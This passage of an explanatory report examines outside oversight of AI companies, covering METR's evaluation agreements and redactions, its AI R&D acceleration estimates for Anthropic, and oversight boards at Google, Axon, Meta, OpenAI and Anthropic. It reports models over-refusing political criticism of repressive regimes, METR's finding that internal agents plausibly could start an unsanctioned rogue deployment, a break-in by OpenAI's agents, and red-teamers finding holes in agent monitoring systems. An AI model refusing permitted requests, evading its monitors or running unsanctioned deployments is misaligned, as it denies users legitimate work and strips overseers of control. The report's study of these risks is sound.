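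The study also covers only what evaluators published. It leaves out faults that companies fixed after a private warning, which makes companies look worse than they are. It also leaves out findings that companies used a redaction right to remove, which makes them look better than they are.

Even when a silent fix works, outsiders lose something, because the evaluator can't retest a repair it doesn't know about.

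Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

The Belfer Center researchers compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies would respond more consistently under formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the other industries. Such rules don't have to give the evaluator power over the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't issue orders. But when it sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department has 90 days by law to reply in writing and explain any refusal. Under a similar rule, each of the 154 findings would at least have a written answer, even if it was a refusal.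 European platforms must already give this kind of answer when an audit isn't fully positive.

### How evaluators' terms changed

Among outside evaluators, METR has the best-documented agreements with AI companies. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by AI models, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Under some of its earlier arrangements, METR needed the company's approval before publishing its reports.

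In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to sustain it against strong security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Tests tied to a product launch could easily miss this risk, since the agents were already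 working inside the companies before any launch. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it regularly.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. But they had other protections:

- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved private information for the report.
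- A company could redact or anonymize any private information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

Companies could leave without public disclosure, which makes the report harder to interpret. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading METR's private assessments of them, the public report would have covered only the four that were most comfortable with their results. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms readers wouldn't have known if it had.

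METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the terms of the pilot and its own judgment. A reader commenting below the summary described the evaluator as the more dependent party. METR rarely pushed back on redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

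If METR dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend, the ones it kept in the report are probably well supported. But it is only slightly reassuring when METR doesn't criticize a company for something.

METR has also placed people inside companies for short, narrow jobs, and lists two in 2026. In one, described in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, described in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have overlooked, even in a system the company built to catch faults, but it doesn't show how many faults the outsiders missed.

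### Pledges and desks

In 2025, the companies still held the position of the Frontier Model Forum, which recommended outside assessment "where appropriate". By mid-September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were calling for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum cites public posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Elon Musk.

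On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent. Anthropic, a signatory, describes the commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

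The accord is voluntary, so it has even less force than New York City's weak law on hiring tools. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little harsh, since the accord mentions independent audits, but a company that later decided against an audit would not be breaking the law.

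On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had acted on its pledge and begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic supplies the six team members' equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

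Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the private evidence and publish their conclusions, so that outsiders know nearly as much about its systems as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests let a second evaluator check the first one's work for mistakes.

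The veto mattered less than the redactions. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had written under older terms. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Evaluators with more access see more confidential information, so companies have more to redact. In November, after a much deeper investigation, METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

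### A company's report and its outside review

The November investigation was about whether AI is speeding up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic assesses this danger in its regular risk reports. METR has reviewed two of those reports, which gives a rare chance to compare a company's self-audit with an outside check of the same claims.

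The first comparison concerned a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. An evaluator can reject such an argument without showing that the risk is high.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages and again rated the risk as low, but "with noticeably less conviction", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models had become too good for the company's best tests to measure further progress. The commentary also mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The company disclosed the gap, but took almost a year to find it through self-auditing.

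Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

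METR published its response on November 5 in two parts, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic's public report, August | METR, November |
|---|---|---|
| How high was the risk of catastrophe from automated research? | Low | Low, for the models of July 15 |
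| How much faster was research? | Significantly, but not yet by a factor of two | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 |
| Had the models reached the early warning threshold? | Not yet a factor of two | Plausibly yes |
| How fast was progress by October? | Not covered | About twice the earlier rate, with wide uncertainty |

Anthropic and METR therefore agreed about the danger at the time. They disagreed about the warning sign, but only slightly. "Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The auditors' readings in Gujarat also tended to fall just below the legal limit, but a single number isn't enough to establish a pattern. Anthropic also shared its doubts with METR, though not with the public in August.

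The factor of two matters because it is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had no part in the project, explains the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the filing for its planned sale of shares, made in the same week as METR's report, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

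Some of the disagreement may come from what people compare today's progress with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go today without AI. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's central guesses for October are that progress is twice as fast as in that period and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. On those figures, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure is higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. Anthropic could then say "not yet a factor of two" while METR said "about twice", and both could be right, so a threshold is of little use as a warning until the company and its evaluator agree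 on how to measure it.

### What readers can check

METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, although it saw their benchmark scores. Its access to documents and interviews resembles the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, but that level also includes testing the system.

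The main public evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other reasonable assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

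A reader with only the public numbers could defend almost any estimate from hardly any acceleration to nearly a threefold one. METR's staff were more confident, though not unanimous, because they had seen other evidence. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Even Cotra, a METR employee, says she could not read her colleagues' reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup.

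Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. The concern about speeding up competitors is a reasonable safety argument, since a paper proving that AI research has sped up might also show competitors how to do it. But a company protecting its business would make the same argument, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

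METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, which they did not always know with the Frontier Risk Report. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question either.

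METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, whose results a program or person can clearly grade. AP (2026) omitted this qualification and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included METR's qualifications but still considered the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

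Outsiders do seem to have learned something new from the investigation. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the scores of the unreleased models make this hard to believe. An outsider with only black-box access to the public models could not have obtained those scores.

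The finding also came late, as METR's review of the July 15 models appeared 16 weeks after that date. If the pace of progress has really doubled, as much progress happened in those 16 weeks as used to happen in 32.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had published its open letter on September 18, while this work was going on. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Casper. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, who should examine its models, its practices and any serious incidents. (METR had just done the last of these for the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.) The letter sets out five minimum conditions, which METR's recent work at Anthropic partly meets:

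| Condition | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings. | METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic gave it free use of its models. |
| Companies embed several organizations with different expertise and let them report disagreements. | Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR disclosed that its own team was divided. |
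| Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms, can speak directly to the company's board, and publish their evidence with only narrow, temporary redactions. | METR described its access and the important redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. | METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but does depend on its permission to enter. |
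| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private talks with staff. | METR saw much internal data and interviewed staff, but did not try unreleased models. Its access has been wider since October. |

The largest gap is in the third row. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, and Anthropic could often rightly say that its research methods qualify. The time limit would therefore probably do more good than the limits on what companies may redact. A training method that is valuable to competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, and the company could then release the evidence with little competitive harm. The release would come too late to affect decisions about the 2026 models, but it would show whether METR had read the evidence correctly. Evaluators who expect such a check have more reason to be careful.

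The second condition matters because evaluators who share a company's offices, tools and documents for months may learn to look where the company looks. In the earlier example, a company that misses 10% of faults and an independent outsider who misses 30% both miss the same 3%. Suppose that embedding the outsider halves its misses to 15%. If its misses are still independent of the company's, both miss only 1.5% of faults, but if the two sets of misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 6.9%. (The calculation is the earlier one for two reviewers, with a different miss rate for each.) Nobody has measured this correlation for embedded evaluators, so the example shows only that better access could in principle make the combined check worse. A second organization with a different background would give some protection, as would researchers who never work inside the company. The letter describes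 embedding as a complement to public transparency and to broader access for independent researchers.

Several signatories run organizations that evaluate AI, and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, so some of them would gain from what they are demanding. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that people who perform evaluations should not also campaign to make them compulsory. It proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses without a mission, which government institutes and civil society groups would hire and direct. This could work if the AI companies no longer did the hiring. Gujarat's auditors were also ordinary businesses, but the factories hired them.

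The same essay suggests that evaluators may also be biased toward alarming results. Frightening findings about a new model's capabilities get attention from the press and on social media, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for them. METR's caution in the Frontier Risk Report points to the opposite bias, toward sparing companies. Which bias is stronger probably depends on whether an evaluator needs publicity more than access.

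### Ties, size and authority

Among METR's critics, the writer SE Gyges objects to its ties to the companies, its size and its lack of authority, and each objection has some merit.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but free use of models has value. METR states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies measure and bill model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Losing this access could be worse than losing a grant for an organization that studies frontier models. METR's record is the best answer to the concern that this dependence could discourage criticism. In May, it publicly rejected Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, and by August it was receiving far more access. This is evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company,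 but one company's good behavior over a few months doesn't prove that the next unwelcome review will be received as well.

The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, which isn't much for judging how fast an entire frontier developer is progressing. METR can afford to grow, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But more money won't quickly produce more people who understand frontier research and don't want to work for a frontier developer. The two red-teaming exercises suggest that a very small team can still be useful if its task is narrow enough, such as finding a few vulnerabilities in a monitoring system, which takes less work than vouching for a whole company.

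METR has no authority to demand a document, delay a release or require a company to answer its findings, and it can do little to change that. It has said in the past that it doesn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. The Belfer Center researchers found that a duty on the company's side was missing, and METR can't create one. A law could do so without changing METR's methods, for example by requiring companies to answer every significant finding in writing within a fixed time.

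The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has raised the problem of evaluators getting access without the public seeing the evidence. After the November assessment, the public knew METR's conclusions but had seen little of the reasoning behind them. Brinsa objects that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. Companies respond that evidence can leak, and evaluators can be breached too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

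Others could read the evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality rules, and a government institute could do so with better security. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if the report could not be released without them, but he supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then see the full assessment and, unlike METR, act on it.

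## Oversight boards and what they did with their powers

An evaluator such as METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but it can't stop a release. A company could give an oversight board that power. The boards companies have set up so far range from a panel of advisers who met twice a year to a group of directors who used their power to fire the chief executive.

### Choices in designing a board

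*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the choices into five groups: the board's duties, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources.

An oversight board's duties could include advising the company's directors, reviewing model releases, helping assess risks, checking how the company manages them, interpreting its ethics principles, and hearing from whistleblowers.

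A board's legal form largely determines whether its decisions can bind the company. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can easily get information, but managers can disband it at any time. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Even then, the worst legal consequence of defying a ruling is liability for breach of contract. The contract can also let the company override a ruling, for example if its directors vote against it by the same majority that the board needed to pass it.

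A company can appoint the board's first members itself or leave this to a special committee. Schuett and colleagues think the board is more independent if it chooses later members itself and if nobody can remove a member over the substance of a decision.

A board's voting rules can determine its decisions. Suppose a board of ten needs two-thirds of all its members, or seven votes, to block a release. If only seven members attend, a single dissenter lets the release go ahead. And if only the company can call a meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency that the company would rather ignore.

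Resources include money, time and information. Here is how five boards compare on some of these choices:

| Board | Members | Who chose them | The most it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | 8 | Google | Give advice |
| Axon's AI ethics board (until 2022) | 11 | Axon | Give advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 21 in late 2025 | A formation committee at first, then the board itself | Overrule Meta on a single post or video |
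| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 in 2025 | OpenAI's directors, from among themselves | Halt the release of a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 at the start | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Elect and remove some of the company's directors |

### Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The council was going to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Google employees petitioned against two of the eight members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest on Twitter. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

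Google's council had no power to stop anything, and it didn't last long enough to show whether Google would have taken its advice. It failed mostly because of how its members were chosen. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving the first appointments to people with enough time and expertise to vet the candidates.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an oversight board that worked for several years. It met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. So a board without formal power can sometimes stop a product, at least when the company is willing to listen.

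In 2022, a majority of Axon's oversight board advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterward, following a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board on that plan, and nine of the eleven members resigned. One of them, Miles Brundage, now campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers.

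The board couldn't prevent the announcement, but Axon paused the project within days of learning about the resignations. But members of an advisory board can resign only once. Axon replaced the board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has far more power, but only over decisions about individual posts. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review the company's decision to remove a post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or to leave one up. Meta can also refer cases, and the board chooses which to hear. Its rulings are binding unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta doesn't have to adopt but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

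The board hears very few of the cases people bring to it:

| Year | Appeals | Decisions | Share that overturned Meta's original decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 1 million | 12 | 75% |
| 2023 | Almost 400,000 | 53 | About 90% |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | Not given |

The figures for 2022 come from Gizmodo and the counts for 2023 from Social Media Today. The 90% figure is from the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), and the 2024 figures are from its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 2024, the board decided roughly one case for every 8,600 appeals.

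The 90% isn't Meta's overall error rate, because the board picks difficult and important cases rather than a random sample of appeals, let alone of everything Meta moderates. Many of its decisions, including 31 of the 65 in 2024, are also "summary decisions" about cases in which Meta had already reversed its decision after the appeal. If these count as overturned, a board that disagreed with Meta in only half of the other 34 cases would still report a rate of 74%.

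The board could learn much more about Meta's error rate by also hearing some appeals chosen at random. If it drew 100 and found that Meta was wrong in 30, it could be 95% confident that Meta was wrong in between about 21% and 40% of all appeals.

In 2022, besides the 12 cases the board decided, Meta concluded that its original decision had been a mistake in 32 others under consideration. The company could have corrected those decisions at any time, but it looked at them again only after being asked from outside. Outside review may therefore be valuable partly because it improves self-auditing.

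A ruling on one post can also expose a fault that affects many others. In 2022, the board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. Software automatically removed every new copy, so one reviewer's mistake could lead to the removal of thousands or millions of posts. Meta has since added a mechanism that helps it find harmless images in the bank.

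### What became of its recommendations

The board asks Meta for proof that it has carried out a recommendation. This was the state of its recommendations in August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
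| Meta says it has done this or already did it, but published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

The annual report's headline figure is that 74% of the recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". (The rows in the table add up to 77%.) *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year report from December 2025, turns this into a claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. That is much too generous. Outsiders can confirm full implementation of 19%, or 34% if they include partial implementation. The true share is probably higher, since Meta may have done some of the work it published no proof of, but a reader can't check that.

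Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove posts that called people it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the board's advice on this, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. Meta also began labeling AI-made images and videos. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million pieces of labeled content and clicked the labels on 6 million of them to learn more.

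The board has much less influence when Meta overhauls its policies. In January 2025, the company ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules. The board criticized the overhaul in April but couldn't restore the old rules. That month, in its first rulings since the change, it upheld Meta's decisions to leave up some controversial posts about transgender people and ordered the company to remove racist slurs. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta welcomed the rulings that left up or restored posts but did not mention the others.

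Critics quoted by Dawn say the board is too small and too slow, and that it can't change Meta's underlying systems. The numbers support the complaint about size. The complaint about Meta's systems is slightly overstated, given the image bank and the "shaheed" rule, but Meta could have refused in both cases.

### Who pays Meta's board

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't respond to a ruling it dislikes by taking back money it has already committed. It committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, according to Tech Economy. The board's annual report describes the 2024 commitment as a contribution of $30 million, but Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes it as at least $30 million a year for three years.

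The trust protects the board from punishment this year, but the board still depends on Meta for the next payment. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* relayed a report that Meta had cut the board's budget and told members it might stop funding them after 2028. In May, board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough to keep the board running through 2028, which leaves its funding after that unsettled.

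It is hard to tell whether this dependence has softened the board's rulings. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the rulings of April 2025 show a shift toward Meta's new, more permissive position on harmful speech. But there were only six rulings, and members may simply have found the arguments for free speech convincing. In September 2026, less than four months after receiving its new funding, the board called Meta's rules on deepfakes fundamentally inadequate, a criticism that a board afraid of Meta would probably have avoided.

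### The board turns to AI

That criticism came with two binding rulings. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board told Meta to take down two deepfakes, one of a local councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations. Meta had decided to leave up the video of the councillor, but the board found that it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Late in 2025, the board had also ruled for the first time on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement. Meta's own review of the period, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), calls that ruling a notable expansion of the board's remit.

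These cases concern AI content on social media, but the board would also like to oversee AI models. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* quotes Carozza describing "really preliminary" conversations with other companies, prompted by the rise of generative AI. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) includes pressing for safeguards in the design of language models and AI agents among his plans for the year. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that taking on new clients would require changes to the board's legal documents, and that Meta hasn't moved forward with the idea.

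So far, the board has mainly done research on AI models. In July 2026, it published a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The board called this "censorship by proxy". It has no power to make any of these companies change their models.

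An appeals board for chatbots would also have trouble finding cases. As Appel points out, people can usually see when a social network removes their post, but a chatbot shapes its answer before they read it. If it leaves out a criticism of a government, the user may never know there was anything to appeal. A user who gets help planning a cyberattack won't report it. A board for AI would need to look for cases itself. It would also need to rule on how a model behaves in general, because overruling a single answer would achieve little.

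### OpenAI's directors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, using the greatest power that the board of any company in the table has tried to exercise. A non-profit then controlled the company, and its directors could replace the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

On November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no detailed explanation. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Within five days, Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

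The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode is not an example of a board trying to stop a dangerous model. It does show that a board's legal authority isn't enough if the people the company can't operate without oppose its decision.

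Schuett and colleagues had listed the threat of employees leaving as something that could make a company obey its ethics board, but at OpenAI, employees used the same threat to defeat the board. The directors might have won more support by publishing their evidence, though we can't know whether it would have persuaded employees, many of whom had a financial interest in the company.

A board also needs a less drastic option than firing the chief executive. OpenAI created one in May 2024 by setting up the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member at first but left in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then chaired the four-member committee, which could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

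In October 2025, this power became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had a say over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The main terms on safety were:

- The committee belongs to the non-profit and can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
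- The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Kolter sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.

The attorneys general made it harder for OpenAI to quietly weaken the committee, but they did less to separate the overseers from the company. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To dismiss the company's directors, the non-profit's board would have to remove most of its own members from the company's board.

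Little about the committee's work is public. In 2024, it made recommendations on OpenAI's safety practices and reviewed the safety assessment of the company's o1 model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it never objects or often gets dangerous releases fixed in private. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, delayed and approved without revealing technical secrets.

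### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect and remove directors. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then gain the right to elect a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

The best-documented actions of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are its appointments to the company's board, including Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both knew how to run a technology company, but neither was known mainly for work on AI safety. Appointing a director is also a slow way to influence a release, and the director may vote against the trustees' wishes or be outvoted.

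The trustees' power is also limited, because a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This lets stockholders correct the trustees' mistakes, which few others could do. But it also means that the trust's independence ultimately depends on investors choosing not to use this power, and a sale of shares like the one Anthropic is planning would change who those investors are.

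### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers describe how they make decisions about dangerous models in documents called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% would mean that the framework fully meets the criterion. Two of the criteria are about boards:

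| Criterion | Companies with meaningful credit |
|---|---|
| A committee of the board of directors that oversees risk | OpenAI (90%), Naver (90%), Anthropic (25%) |
| A further oversight body outside the board of directors | Anthropic (75%) |

Stelling and colleagues count three companies with board-level oversight of this kind, but Anthropic gets only partial credit because its framework names no risk committee. Anthropic's full board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on what models can do and how well the safeguards work. The other nine companies score 10% or less. On the second criterion, Google DeepMind gets 10% because it mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but doesn't say whether they advise or oversee. Ten companies get nothing.

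Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the framework, the trustees received the same reports as the directors, learned of decisions to deploy a model before the company went ahead, and had to be consulted on changes to the policy. They couldn't veto deployments or policy changes. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic issued a new version of the policy that dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The company explained its reasons at length, but the trustees had no power to block the change.

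OpenAI's framework goes further, because the board may reverse management's decisions. Management still makes the initial decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can act without waiting for its internal safety advisers.

The scores measure what companies have written down. A company could have an active risk committee and not mention it, or describe an excellent one that rarely meets. The scores do show that most of the twelve haven't publicly committed to letting anyone above management review these decisions.

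### The case for boards, and the objections

The best argument for an oversight board is that it can overrule the company. By the Oversight Board's own account, Meta has obeyed all of its binding rulings on individual posts. But Meta has demonstrably carried out only about a third of the board's non-binding recommendations, even in part, so making decisions binding seems to help a lot.

It probably isn't the whole explanation, because deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, while some of the recommendations would require it to rebuild large systems. Delaying a frontier model could cost its developer a lot of money, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its committee has ever imposed such a cost. Meta's good record of following rulings that cost it little shouldn't make us confident that a developer would accept an expensive one.

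Boards also depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts, delay them, or bury them in long documents. The two most powerful boards both had this problem. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Meta's board examined the company's cross-check program after a whistleblower had exposed it. The program gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, so harmful posts could stay up for days or even months.

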